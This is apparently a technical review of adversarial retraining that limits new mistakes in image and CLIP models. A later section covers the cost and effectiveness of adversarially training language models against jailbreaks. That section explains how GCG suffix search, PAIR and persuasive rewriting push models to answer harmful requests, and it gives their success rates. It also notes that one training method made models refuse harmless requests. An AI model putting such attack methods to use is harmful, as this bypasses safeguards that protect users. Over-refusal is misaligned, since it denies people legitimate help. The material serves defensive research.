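A team can limit how far retraining changes a working model by giving robustness less weight in the training loss, training the new model to copy the old one, keeping the new weights near the old ones, or running both models together. None of these methods can bring the rate of negative flips below the drop in clean accuracy. In the constructed case with 9.5% negative flips and an 8-point drop, perfect copying could reduce negative flips by only 1.5 points. Reducing them further would require a robust model with higher clean accuracy.

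### Less weight on robustness

In TRADES, $\beta$ sets how heavily the loss penalizes changes in the output under attack. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different values of $\beta$ and tested it with 20-step PGD at a budget of about 8/255. For each increase in $\beta$, the last column shows the points of robust accuracy gained for each point of clean accuracy lost.

| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust points gained per clean point lost |
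|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% | 6.4 |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 0.5 |

For this network, raising $\beta$ above 3 reduces clean accuracy more than it improves robustness. But with a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 6 increased robust accuracy by 7.5 points and reduced clean accuracy by 3.7 points. The best value therefore depends on the network, and testing each value requires another training run.

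Zhang and colleagues illustrate the extremes of $\beta$ with an artificial task. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into stripes as wide as the attacker's budget, and the correct label alternates from stripe to stripe. A classifier that has learned the stripes gets every clean input right and every attacked input wrong, because the attacker can always reach the next stripe. A classifier that always gives the same answer is right half the time, with or without an attack. Training favours the classifier that has learned the stripes when $\beta$ is very small and the constant one when $\beta$ is very large.

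TRADES compares the network only with the labels and with itself, so it does nothing to preserve the original model's particular answers. Two TRADES networks with equal clean accuracy can have quite different numbers of negative flips. The penalty on changed outputs needs no labels, so a team can also apply it to unlabelled inputs from actual use.

### Copying the old model's answers

Yan and colleagues developed positive-congruent training (PCT) to reduce negative flips directly. It adds a penalty for departing from the old model's class scores:

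$$L(f(x),y)+\big(a+b\,\mathbf 1[\hat y^{\text{old}}(x)=y]\big)\,D\big(f(x),f^{\text{old}}(x)\big),\qquad D(u,v)=\tfrac12\|u-v\|^2$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of class scores before they are converted to probabilities. The weight $a$ applies to every training image and $b$ only to images that the old model got right. A larger $b$ therefore preserves correct answers without also preserving mistakes.

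Yan and colleagues tested this by training the same ImageNet network twice from different random starts, without adversarial training. PCT reduced negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35%, and the error rate barely changed (30.3% without PCT and 30.5% with it). Giving more weight to the images that the old model got right reduced flips only to 5.72%, so the old model's scores evidently contain useful information that the labels lack. PCT needs one forward pass through the old model for each training image, which adds about a third to the computation of ordinary training.

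Angioni and colleagues adapted the idea to robust models in two ways. Positive-congruent adversarial training (PCAT) uses the PCT loss on attacked images. Robustness-congruent adversarial training (RCAT) assumes that the team already has a more robust model to replace the old one. It starts from a copy of this new model and minimizes

$$\max_{\delta}\Big[c\,L(f(x'),y)+a\,D\big(f(x'),f^{\text{new}}(x')\big)+b\,\mathbf 1[\hat y^{\text{old}}(x')=y]\,D\big(f(x'),f^{\text{old}}(x')\big)\Big]$$

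where $x'=x+\delta$ is the attacked image and $a+b+c=1$. The term with $a$ preserves what the new model has learned. The term with $b$ copies the old model, but only on attacked images that it gets right, because copying its other answers would teach the new model to fail under attack. Angioni and colleagues tried four settings, from $a=0.75$ and $b=0.2$ to $a=0.3$ and $b=0.6$, which left only 5 to 10% of the weight for the labels. They chose the setting with the lowest sum of negative flips and robustness negative flips on held-out images.

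#### Results for robust models

Angioni and colleagues first swapped seven robust CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench for one another, without further training. Even when the new network was more robust on average, about 2 to 6% of images were robustness negative flips, meaning that the old network withstood attacks on them but the new one did not.

They then chose ten of these replacements in which the new network had better clean and robust accuracy but at least 3% robustness negative flips. They fine-tuned the new network for 12 epochs with each method. PCT used only clean images, while PCAT and RCAT used single-step attacks from a random start. They tested robustness on 2,000 images with a self-adjusting, 50-step version of PGD. They also tested four ImageNet replacements at 4/255. The table shows the average change from plain replacement in percentage points. Negative numbers are improvements.

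| Dataset and method | Clean error | Negative flips | Robust error | Robustness negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PCT | −4.62 | −1.58 | +15.14 | +11.05 |
| CIFAR-10, PCAT | −2.59 | −1.12 | +4.38 | +2.16 |
| CIFAR-10, RCAT | −1.62 | −1.00 | +0.29 | −0.18 |
| ImageNet, PCT | −3.40 | −0.29 | +26.71 | +18.35 |
| ImageNet, PCAT | +0.38 | +0.24 | −0.08 | +0.02 |
| ImageNet, RCAT | −0.41 | −0.45 | −1.41 | −0.57 |

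The ImageNet rows are averages of the results for the individual updates. The paper's own summary gives somewhat different averages, such as −0.55 and −0.66 for the two kinds of flips with RCAT, which do not match the individual results.

On CIFAR-10, plain replacement caused 2.9% negative flips on average, and RCAT removed about a third of them with almost no loss of robustness. But it hardly reduced the robustness negative flips it was designed to prevent, lowering them by an average of 0.18 points, or fewer than four of the 2,000 test images. In one of the ten updates, plain replacement would have been the better choice, because RCAT raised these flips from 4.0% to 5.0%.

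PCT removed the most negative flips but lost much of the model's robustness. In the worst case, robust error rose from 40.65% to 84.05%. PCT had fewer negative flips than the other methods mostly because its clean accuracy was higher. Measured by the relative flip rate, which adjusts for this difference, PCT, PCAT and RCAT preserved the old model's correct answers about equally well. The rate was 20 to 21% for all three, compared with about 28% for plain replacement.

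It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from copying the old model. The study has no control in which the new network gets the same 12 epochs of adversarial training without the copying terms. That training alone might also have raised clean accuracy and removed some flips.

Angioni and colleagues also used RCAT for four ImageNet updates in a row, each time copying the model from the previous update. Both kinds of flips stayed at about 2% per update, and the final model had a robust error of 39.2%, compared with 70.3% for PCT. They also proved that with a limit on flips, training still approaches the best model that obeys the limit at the usual rate as data increases. That model may be less accurate than the best model without the limit.

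RCAT runs the fixed old and new models on every attacked image, as well as the model being trained. With a single-step attack and three networks of the same size, this adds at least 40% to the computation. The increase is larger if the attack also takes gradients through the fixed models.

Both models in every pair were already robust, so the study does not measure what happens when a team replaces an undefended model with a robust one, which is the more common reason for adversarial retraining.

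### Why copying an undefended original can bring back its weakness

The toy classifier from the beginning, with the score $2x_1-0.1x_2$, shows the problem. It misclassifies the attacked input (−0.1, 0.8), so a new model that copies it on attacked inputs learns the same wrong answer.

Training a new model to copy the original's scores can preserve the original's weakness to attack, even if the copying is only on clean inputs. Suppose the new model has to match the original's scores on two clean inputs, 0.14 on (0.1, 0.6) and 0.98 on (0.5, 0.2). Only the original weights, 2 and −0.1, give both scores, so the new model answers both inputs correctly but is exactly as easy to attack as the original.

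A deep network has enough weights to match the original model's scores on clean images and still behave differently under attack. However, those scores depend partly on the predictive but fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found, and the new model can easily reproduce them by relying on the same patterns. Training on the labels alone encourages this less, because the new model only has to get the class right.

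The filter in RCAT would not solve this problem for an undefended original. RCAT's attack targets the model in training, so the original may still get some of the attacked images right. The new model would then copy the original's scores at points very close to others where the original fails. If the filter instead accepted only images on which the original withstood a direct attack, almost none would pass, and the copying term would have almost no effect.

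It is uncertain how serious this is in practice. Robustness fell under PCT, but PCT trained only on clean images, which can remove robustness without any copying. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a more relevant comparison, between TeCoA and PMG-AFT, a method for CLIP that adds a penalty to TeCoA for departing from the undefended original's outputs on attacked images. At a budget of 2/255, copying did almost no harm to robust accuracy, which was 26.5% with PMG-AFT and 26.9% with TeCoA. It did not improve clean accuracy either, which was 40.1% with PMG-AFT and 40.4% with TeCoA. The attacks in training target the new model, so they may have fooled the original less thoroughly than attacks computed against it would have.

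For an attacked image, the original model's output on the clean version is a safer training target. The new model then learns to match that output without learning how the attack changes it.

### Copying the original's embeddings

FARE uses this safer target for CLIP's image encoder, which turns a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that other software can compare with text or process further. Its objective is

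$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|f_\theta(x+\delta)-f_{\text{original}}(x)\big\|^2\Big]$$

It needs no labels. TeCoA, which trains on class descriptions instead, preserves only what helps to distinguish the classes in the training data.

*Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (Nguyen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared both methods with a combination called CARE. All the encoders are versions of ViT-L/14 fine-tuned on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy on 13 other datasets. The attack was AutoAttack at 4/255, run on 1,000 images per dataset.

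| Encoder and training budget | Clean, ImageNet | Clean, others | Robust, ImageNet | Robust, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2% | 60.0% | 37.3% | 27.0% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2% | 67.0% | 16.6% | 20.5% |
| CARE, 2/255 | 80.7% | 63.6% | 40.3% | 30.3% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2% | 54.2% | 44.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4% | 61.1% | 33.3% | 32.4% |
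| CARE, 4/255 | 78.1% | 62.2% | 47.1% | 34.5% |

With a training budget of 2/255, FARE lost 6 points of clean accuracy on the other datasets and TeCoA lost 13. But FARE was much less robust than TeCoA on ImageNet. One likely reason is that the original embedding partly reflects fragile patterns. An encoder that has to withstand attacks can't reproduce that part of the embedding reliably, and trying to may leave less capacity for features it could make robust.

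FARE's main setting is the training budget. Raising it from 2/255 to 4/255 lowered clean accuracy on the other datasets by another 6 points and raised robust accuracy there by 12. Losses on some subjects were again much larger than the average. On satellite images, clean accuracy fell from 62.6% to about 26% with all three methods, even at the smaller budget.

CARE trains a TeCoA encoder and a FARE encoder side by side, starting from the same CLIP weights. An added penalty pulls each encoder's outputs on clean images toward the other's. After every step, the method adds a small share of both sets of weights to a running average, which becomes the final encoder and takes no longer to run than the original. When trained with perturbations of up to 4/255, CARE did better than both separate methods on all four measures. At 2/255, FARE kept more clean accuracy than CARE on the other datasets.

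Training two encoders takes about twice as much computation because CARE runs both throughout, even though it splits the usual ten attack steps into five shared and five separate ones. CARE's advantage under attack was also less consistent with a smaller encoder, ViT-B/32. It was 3 points less robust than TeCoA on ImageNet but 2.6 points more robust on the other datasets.

Wang and colleagues' own method, DAFT, extends FARE by also pulling the embedding of an attacked picture toward that of its caption and away from that of the most similar wrong caption. They trained all the methods on COCO, a set of captioned photographs, and tested them on 11 other datasets. DAFT raised robust accuracy at 2/255 from FARE's 37.7% to 38.9% and lowered clean accuracy from 58.3% to 57.4%. A training step took 162 seconds, compared with 159 for FARE. FARE users therefore have little to gain from switching unless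 they already have good captions.

FARE's advantage is greater in systems that use the encoder as a component. Wang and colleagues put each encoder into LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, without retraining the rest of the system. On clean pictures, LLaVA's caption score, which measures agreement with human captions, fell from 102.4 to 82.7 with FARE and to 64.7 with TeCoA. The rest of LLaVA was trained on the original encoder's embeddings, so it works better with an encoder that keeps them similar.

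### Staying close to the original weights

Fine-tuning the original model for a few epochs saves computation and limits change without an additional penalty. The settings are the number of epochs and the learning rate. A short run may still damage abilities that the training data does not cover. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), for example, a language model was trained further, adversarially, on one task, IOI, in which it must work out which person a sentence refers to. Its accuracy on this task was then 99.4%, compared with 99.7% for the original, and an attack raised its loss by 0.36 instead of 1.64. On a second task, its score fell to 0.442, compared with 0.671 for a control that had the same kind of continued training without attacks. The obvious remedy is to include examples of every important task in the fine-tuning data.

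Other methods pull the weights back toward their original values during training. Prior weight decay does this slightly at every step. Elastic weight consolidation pulls more strongly on weights that matter more to the original model's predictions. If the original model was not defended against adversarial attacks, both methods also pull the network back toward being vulnerable to them.

#### Interpolation after training

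Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, leave training unchanged and mix the weights afterwards:

$$\theta_\lambda=\lambda\,\theta_{\text{old}}+(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

They tested this on text classifiers for virtual assistants, banking questions and news, fine-tuning each new model from the old one after adding either more training examples or new classes. In all but one experiment, some $\lambda$ above zero significantly reduced negative flips while keeping the accuracy of a model trained on the enlarged data. The largest reduction was about threefold. Interpolation also balanced accuracy and flips better than copying outputs or pulling back the weights during training.

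These updates did not involve adversarial training. If the original model is undefended, interpolation can remove robustness while clean accuracy remains acceptable. Suppose adversarial training changes the toy classifier's weights from (2, −0.1) to (1, 1). At a budget of 0.2, the worst attack on the input (0.1, 0.6) then leaves a score of 0.30, so the answer stays correct. With $\lambda=0.5$, the score under attack is 0.03, just above zero. With $\lambda=0.6$, it is −0.02 and the attack succeeds, although the clean score is still well above zero at 0.36.

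Every image has its own threshold, so a team has to measure robust accuracy at each $\lambda$. It can try values in steps of 0.1 without more training, recomputing the normalization statistics for each mixture and testing the mixture with PGD on held-out images. It can then pick the $\lambda$ with the fewest negative flips among those that meet the robustness target, and confirm the choice with AutoAttack.

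Interpolating between two networks' weights may not produce a useful model at any mixing value between 0 and 1. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work in which merging a network trained for clean accuracy with one trained for robustness could become unstable. The remedy was to periodically copy the merged weights back into both networks during training. Interpolating between independently trained networks is even less likely to work, because neurons in the same position usually have different roles in each network.

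Schumann and colleagues also fine-tuned several new models from the old one, each with a different random seed, and averaged them before interpolating. This reduced flips further but requires a training run for each model. Another version moves the weights most important to the old model further back toward their old values. This is risky if the old model was undefended, because those weights may be the ones that respond to fragile patterns.

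#### Edits to a few layers

Schumann and colleagues found that interpolation did better than two methods meant to preserve a network's behaviour by changing only a small part of it. BitFit trains only the constants added at each layer, and IA³ learns only factors that rescale internal values. This comparison again did not include attacks.

The choice of layers to retrain affects robustness. If the frozen early layers produce almost the same internal values for an attacked image of a dog as for an ordinary image of a cat, the later layers can't separate the two. This may be why retraining only the last layers of the cancer-detection network did not stop new attacks.

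Editing the last layer may be more useful after the whole network has been adversarially trained. Klabunde and colleagues' robust networks agreed more when they were given new final layers. A team could therefore keep the robust early layers and train only a new final layer to recover some of the original network's answers. This can bring back some of the vulnerability to attack, so the edited network needs a new robustness test.

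### Combining both models at run time

A team can also keep the original and average its probabilities with those of the retrained model:

$$p(x)=w\,p_{\text{retrained}}(x)+(1-w)\,p_{\text{original}}(x)$$

Suppose the retrained model has a weight of $w=0.75$ and assigns a clean image a 35% probability of being in the right class and 45% of being in a wrong one. If the original model assigns 98% and 2% to the same classes, the weighted averages are about 51% and 34%, so the combination corrects the mistake. Averaging works best where the original model is confident and the retrained model is unsure.

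Under attack, the original may give a wrong class 100%. The combined answer is still certain to be right if the retrained model's probability for the right class exceeds that of every other class by more than

$$\frac{1-w}{w}$$

The required lead is 33 points for $w=0.75$ and 11 points for $w=0.9$. There is no guarantee when $w$ is 0.5 or lower. Robust networks tend to have low confidence, so many of their correct answers may lack a lead of 33 points. Some of these answers will still survive, because one small alteration has to fool the original without also making the retrained model less confident.

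The average should use probabilities instead of raw class scores. Scores have no upper limit, so an attack could make the original model's scores large enough to outweigh the retrained model's at almost any $w$. The robustness test has to attack the combined model, using gradients through both models. Running two networks of equal size doubles the computation for every input.

Yan and colleagues averaged raw scores, but only among ordinary networks. Replacing one group of ImageNet networks with another gave 1.70% negative flips, compared with 6.44% when a single network replaced another. Each group had about 16 times as many weights as a single network, and part of the improvement came from the groups' lower error rate. A team whose original model is a single network cannot get the full benefit, because the method requires both the old and new models to be groups.

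Some run-time defences keep only the original model and correct its inputs or embeddings. COLA, for example, moves CLIP's image embeddings closer to the text embeddings of the classes. In Fu and Zhang's comparison, it averages 62.0% clean and 46.2% robust accuracy over nine datasets. The original model's clean accuracy is 59.6%, so COLA appears to avoid any loss of clean accuracy. But the attack budget was only 1/255, and Fu and Zhang do not state whether the attack took the correction into account. An attacker who knows about the correction can include it when computing the gradient, so these results do not justify replacing adversarial training where attacks are a real danger.

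### Which method suits which constraint

| Constraint | Suitable method | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy has a fixed lower limit | TRADES with a smaller $\beta$ | Whether robust accuracy still meets its target |
| The old model is already robust, and a better one is available | RCAT | Whether it beats plain replacement on held-out images |
| Other software relies on the image embeddings | FARE | Accuracy on every subject the system handles |
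| The classes are fixed and appear in the training data | TeCoA, or CARE if twice the training cost is acceptable | Clean accuracy on those classes |
| There is no time for another training run | Interpolation between the original and a model fine-tuned from it | Robust accuracy at each $\lambda$ |
| New mistakes are costly and running two models is affordable | Averaging the probabilities, with $w$ above 0.5 | AutoAttack on the combination |

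For an undefended image classifier, a reasonable first attempt is to fine-tune the original briefly with TRADES, then interpolate if there are still too many negative flips. None of the studies above measured negative flips between an undefended original and its robust successor, so a team needs to measure them on its own data before relying on either step.

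## The cost of adversarially training language models

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and an attacker can only swap one token for another. No token is a slightly altered version of another, so the small gradient steps that quickly find attacks on images do not produce real text. Finding one adversarial prompt for a model with 7 billion parameters (weights) can take 20 minutes on an A100 GPU, and adversarial training needs thousands of such prompts. Methods that need less compute avoid most of this search by attacking the numbers inside the model instead of the text.

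### Searching over tokens

These attacks usually try to make a model answer a harmful request that it would normally refuse. In a suffix attack, the attacker adds a string of tokens to the request and looks for the string that makes a chosen harmful reply most likely. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a suffix of ten, there are about $10^{45}$ possible strings.

The standard search method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), improves the suffix one token at a time. The model converts each token into an embedding, and a backward pass gives the gradient with respect to the embedding's values. GCG uses the gradient to find replacements that might help, but the gradient is only reliable for tiny changes to the embedding, and a new token changes the whole embedding. GCG therefore tries several hundred of these replacements and keeps the best. With 512 candidates, each step takes 513 forward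 passes and one backward pass.

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, made this affordable enough for training with a method called R2D2. They took the idea from free training, which carries each perturbation over to the next update:

1. Keep a pool of 180 harmful requests, each with its current adversarial suffix.
2. At every training step, draw eight of them and improve their suffixes with five GCG steps against the current weights.
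3. Update the weights to make a refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely. Train on ordinary conversations at the same time, so that the model stays useful.
4. Every 50 steps, reset a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

The run had 500 steps and took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. Searching from scratch for each of the 4,000 suffixes would have taken over 1,300 GPU-hours. GCG succeeded against the finished model 5.9% of the time, compared with 30.2% for the next most robust model tested. The improvement was smaller against attacks that work differently from GCG, such as PAIR, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request.

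### Perturbing the embeddings

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, skip the token search. Their method, CAT, adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the embeddings of a harmful request $x$ and uses ten PGD steps to make the harmful reply $\hat y$ as likely as possible. The budget limits the size of the change to each token's embedding. The weights then minimize

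$$\mathbb E\big[-\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)+\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\big]-\mathbb E_{\text{ordinary}}\big[\log f_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $f_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to reply $y$. In the first expectation $y$ is a refusal, and in the second it is a normal answer to an ordinary request. The term with $\hat y$ has no lower limit, because the model can always make the harmful reply still less likely. Xhonneux and colleagues saw this term take over the training and make models refuse harmless requests, so they added a cut-off beyond which further progress counts for almost nothing.

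Their second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations because it compares the model with its original version $f_0$:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\left[\left(\log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{f_0(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{f_0(\hat y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

With $\beta=0.25$, the last term is 2. The loss is then zero when the new model's odds of a refusal over the harmful reply, under attack, are $e^2$ (about 7.4) times the original model's odds without an attack. Raising the odds further increases the loss again, which limits how far the new model moves from the original. The original receives only the unperturbed request, so the new model does not copy the original's behaviour under attack. Xhonneux and colleagues found that training with a related version of the loss became unstable when they also perturbed the original's input.

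#### How much cheaper it is

Attacking one example with R2D2's five GCG steps takes 2,565 forward and five backward passes, or 2,570 in total. Ten PGD steps take 20 passes, so R2D2's attack needs 128.5 times as many. For the whole training run, Xhonneux and colleagues count 165.6 million passes for R2D2 and 553,000 for CAPO, from which they get their figure of 299 times. They count 234,000 for CAT, so R2D2 needs about 708 times as many passes as CAT.

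The figures for whole runs are probably too high. They assume 2,000 training steps with 32 attacked requests each, based on the settings in R2D2's public code, while *HarmBench* gives 500 steps with eight each. Xhonneux and colleagues timed an R2D2 update at 1,568 seconds on one A100. At that speed, 2,000 updates would take about 870 GPU-hours, almost seven times what Mazeika and colleagues report. With the *HarmBench* settings and the same number of ordinary examples per step, R2D2 needs about 10.5 million passes, 19 times as many as CAPO and 45 times as many as CAT. The ratio of 128.5 per attacked example does not depend on these settings.

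A single-step attack would reduce the computation further. By the same count, CAPO needs a quarter as many passes with one PGD step as with ten. On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the one-step version lowered GCG's success rate by 62.5 points, compared with 52.5 for the ten-step version, but lost slightly more general ability. Xhonneux and colleagues tested the one-step version only with GCG. Single-step training can cause catastrophic overfitting in image classifiers, so a team using it should monitor the model with a multi-step attack on the embeddings.

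### Perturbing the hidden layers

Latent adversarial training, or LAT, applies the perturbation deeper in the network. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, split the model into a first part $f$, which turns text into internal values, and a second part $g$, which turns those values into a reply. The attack changes the values between them to make the harmful reply likely, and training then teaches the model to refuse anyway:

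$$\min_\theta\;L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,y\big),\qquad \delta=\arg\min_{\delta'}L\big(g(f(x)+\delta'),\,\hat y\big)$$

They expected perturbing hidden layers to work better than changing the input because deeper layers represent more abstract features, closer to the behaviour they wanted to remove. They perturbed four evenly spaced layers at once, each with its own limit on the size of the perturbation, and also attacked the embeddings.

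The combined method took nine times as many passes as ordinary refusal training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests but doesn't attack it during training. Compared with refusal training, the combined method reduced the success rate of GCG attacks on Llama 3 8B from 3.9% to 0.9%, and of PAIR attacks from 14.3% to 3.3%.

Sheshadri and colleagues also ran R2D2 themselves. By their count, their own method uses over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2, but it took only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours. The smaller figure is close to the ratio of 45 calculated above for CAT, so the pass count may again be based on a larger R2D2 run than the real one. Hardware may also process GCG's many independent forward passes more efficiently than PGD steps, which must run one after another. The ratio of GPU-hours is more useful for planning a budget.

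### Attacking a smaller copy

In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) reduced the computation needed for LAT on language models used as classifiers, for example to detect spam. They estimated that an eight-step attack accounts for about two-thirds of the computation in LAT, so they computed the attack's perturbation on a smaller copy of the model and applied it to the full model. To make the copy, they scored each neuron in the model's feed-forward blocks by its activation times its gradient and removed the 25% with the lowest scores.

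They also leave the model's weights fixed and train only a small correction to the internal values at one layer. On average, this correction has 0.0118% as many parameters as the model; for Llama 3.1 8B, it has about half a million. The table gives their estimated FLOPs per 512-token training example and GCG's success rate against film-review classifiers. Without a defence, GCG succeeded at least 97% of the time.

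| Method | Trillion FLOPs, Llama 8B | Qwen 3B | Pythia 1.4B | GCG success, Llama 8B | Qwen 3B | Pythia 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 3,750 | 331 | 162 | 58% | 35% | 19% |
| CAT | 185 | 76 | 32 | 8% | 35% | 19% |
| LAT | 167 | 66 | 29 | 2% | 10% | 14% |
| He and colleagues | 140 | 39 | 20 | 15% | 26% | 33% |

R2D2 uses only 5 to 22 times as much compute as LAT here, because this version spreads the compute for each search over several training examples.

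The new method uses 29.6% fewer FLOPs than LAT on average, but only 16% fewer for Llama. The formulas from He and colleagues give the 16% figure only for a copy with no neurons removed. With 25% of neurons removed, the saving would be about 28%. They call the loss of robustness moderate, but GCG's average success rate rises from about 9% to 25%.

Measured time fell by 32% for Pythia and 13% for Qwen, a less consistent drop than in FLOPs. Peak memory fell by 57% for Pythia and 74% for Qwen, which may matter more to a team whose GPU cannot hold the full training run.

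The choice of which neurons to remove strongly affects robustness. In the Pythia experiment, removing 25% by score raised GCG's success rate from 26% to 33%, but removing 25% at random raised it to 95%. Removing half by score raised it to 89%. Perturbations computed on a poor copy evidently have little effect on the full model, so training on them hardly improves its resistance to attacks.

### A worked comparison for 7 billion parameters

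A forward pass through a language model takes about two FLOPs per parameter per token. For a model with 7 billion parameters and an example of 100 tokens, that is $1.4\times10^{12}$ FLOPs, called one unit below. As with images, an ordinary training step takes three units, and an attack can skip the weight gradients.

Each adversarial method in the table trains on one clean and one attacked example:

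- **R2D2** needs 2,570 units for the attack and six for the update.
- **CAT** needs 20 units for the attack. Its update takes four because it trains only small added modules and computes no gradients for the model's own weights.
- **LAT** needs 14.75 units for eight attack steps, because the backward pass stops at the attacked layer, the position of which comes from the Llama experiment. The other seven units are for the update and an extra forward pass.
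- **LAT with a pruned copy** needs 12.3 units for the attack and 3.4 for the update.

The last column assumes an A100 that performs 150 trillion FLOPs per second, about half its rated speed.

| Method | Units | FLOPs | Relative to ordinary training | GPU time for 10,000 attacked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, clean example only | 3 | $4.2\times10^{12}$ | 1 | 5 minutes |
| R2D2 | 2,576 | $3.6\times10^{15}$ | 859 | 67 hours |
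| CAT | 24 | $3.4\times10^{13}$ | 8 | 37 minutes |
| LAT | 21.75 | $3.0\times10^{13}$ | 7.3 | 34 minutes |
| LAT with a pruned copy | 15.7 | $2.2\times10^{13}$ | 5.2 | 24 minutes |

At 20 minutes each, 10,000 full GCG searches would take over 3,300 hours. Replacing the token search saves days. Pruning the copy saves another ten minutes, which is hardly worth the lost robustness on a run of this size but could be worthwhile for a much larger model or when memory is limited.

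R2D2 takes 107 times as much compute as CAT in this example. Adding ordinary conversations lowers this ratio because both methods have to process them. The ratio falls to about 70 with seven ordinary conversations for each harmful request, the proportion CAT uses.

### Robustness to real prompts

An image classifier trained with PGD learns from the same kind of alteration it will face in a test, but a language model trained with CAT or LAT does not. Their budgets allow small shifts around the original request, while a new suffix or a complete rewrite replaces whole tokens and usually falls far outside the budget. Any protection against real prompts therefore depends on generalization and has to be measured.

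Xhonneux and colleagues found that the protection often carries over. After CAT, GCG's success rate against Mistral 7B fell from 87.5% to 17.5%. In a control experiment on Gemma, the same kind of fine-tuning as CAPO but without the perturbations lowered GCG's success rate by only 2.5 points, so most of the improvement came from the perturbations. CAT helped less against PAIR, whose success rate against Mistral fell only from 90% to 77.5%. Each of these tests used 40 requests, so a difference of 2.5 points is one request.

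They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and suggest that embedding attacks, which need less compute, could be used in place of GCG. The reported p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of only four models, all of them versions of Gemma. The correlation also doesn't cover rewritten requests, where the protection was weakest.

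*MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) combines both kinds of attack. It first rewrites a harmful request using a fixed list of persuasion strategies, which takes little compute, and then perturbs the embeddings of the result. The table shows attack success rates against Zephyr 7B. The last column counts a request if any attack in the study worked on it, including several not shown here.

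| Training | Persuasive rewriting | PAIR | GCG | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100% |
| R2D2 | 65.0% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 77.5% |
| CAT, retrained for the study | 25.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% | 67.5% |
| Rewritten requests only | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 77.5% |
| MixAT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% |
| MixAT with GCG suffixes | 0.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% |

A model trained only on rewritten requests remains vulnerable to GCG, while CAT alone leaves it vulnerable to rewriting. MixAT is no better than CAT against GCG, so its advantage comes from the rewritten requests. Adding GCG suffixes to training halves the share of requests on which at least one attack works, but costs eight times as much. The success rates come in steps of 2.5 points, so the test again seems to have used 40 requests, in which case the halving is a difference of three requests.

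In the same study, at least one attack worked on 97.5% of requests to one LAT version of Zephyr. The LAT version of Llama 3 8B that Sheshadri and colleagues had published did much better, at 40%, but when Dékány and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with LAT themselves, the figure was 67.5%. LAT's protection apparently depends a lot on the starting model and the training settings, so a good result for one model is weak evidence that LAT will protect another.

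LAT seems to work especially poorly on short inputs. He et al. trained Pythia to decide whether two passwords match, using inputs of only 12 to 20 tokens, and attacked it with ten-token suffixes. GCG succeeded 92% of the time without a defence, 88% after LAT, 52% after their own method and 4% after R2D2, which trains on real suffixes. On longer emails, LAT reduced GCG's success rate from 96% to 29%. A team with short inputs may therefore need at least some token search during training.

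### When attackers also spend more

Measuring attack success at a single compute budget can make a model look safer than it is. In He and colleagues' tests, GCG ran for only ten steps. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) found that success rates rise smoothly with the attacker's compute, even after adversarial training. They trained classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, adding 200 new GCG attacks to a pool in each round. Five rounds reduced attack success on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, but more FLOPs in total.

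Howe and colleagues then calculated how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate on spam detection. If the defender has spent $D$ on adversarial training, the attacker needs roughly

$$A\propto D^{s},\qquad s<1$$

for every model size they studied. With an illustrative $s=0.5$, a defender who spends four times as much forces the attacker to spend only twice as much. The attacker therefore gains if both double their compute.

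This exponent describes growth and doesn't show whether the attacker or the defender uses more compute in total. The defender trains the model once, while the attacker has to spend compute on every input. In one experiment, adversarial training with 0.001% of the pretraining compute cut the success rate of a fixed attack from 50% to below 10%. Each attack used 0.0001% of the pretraining compute, so all of the adversarial training took about as much compute as ten attacks.

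The attacker's advantage also shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that very large models could eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. That suggestion extrapolates from classifiers trained and tested with similar attacks. When they placed the adversarial tokens before the text instead of after it, robustness didn't transfer reliably at any model size.

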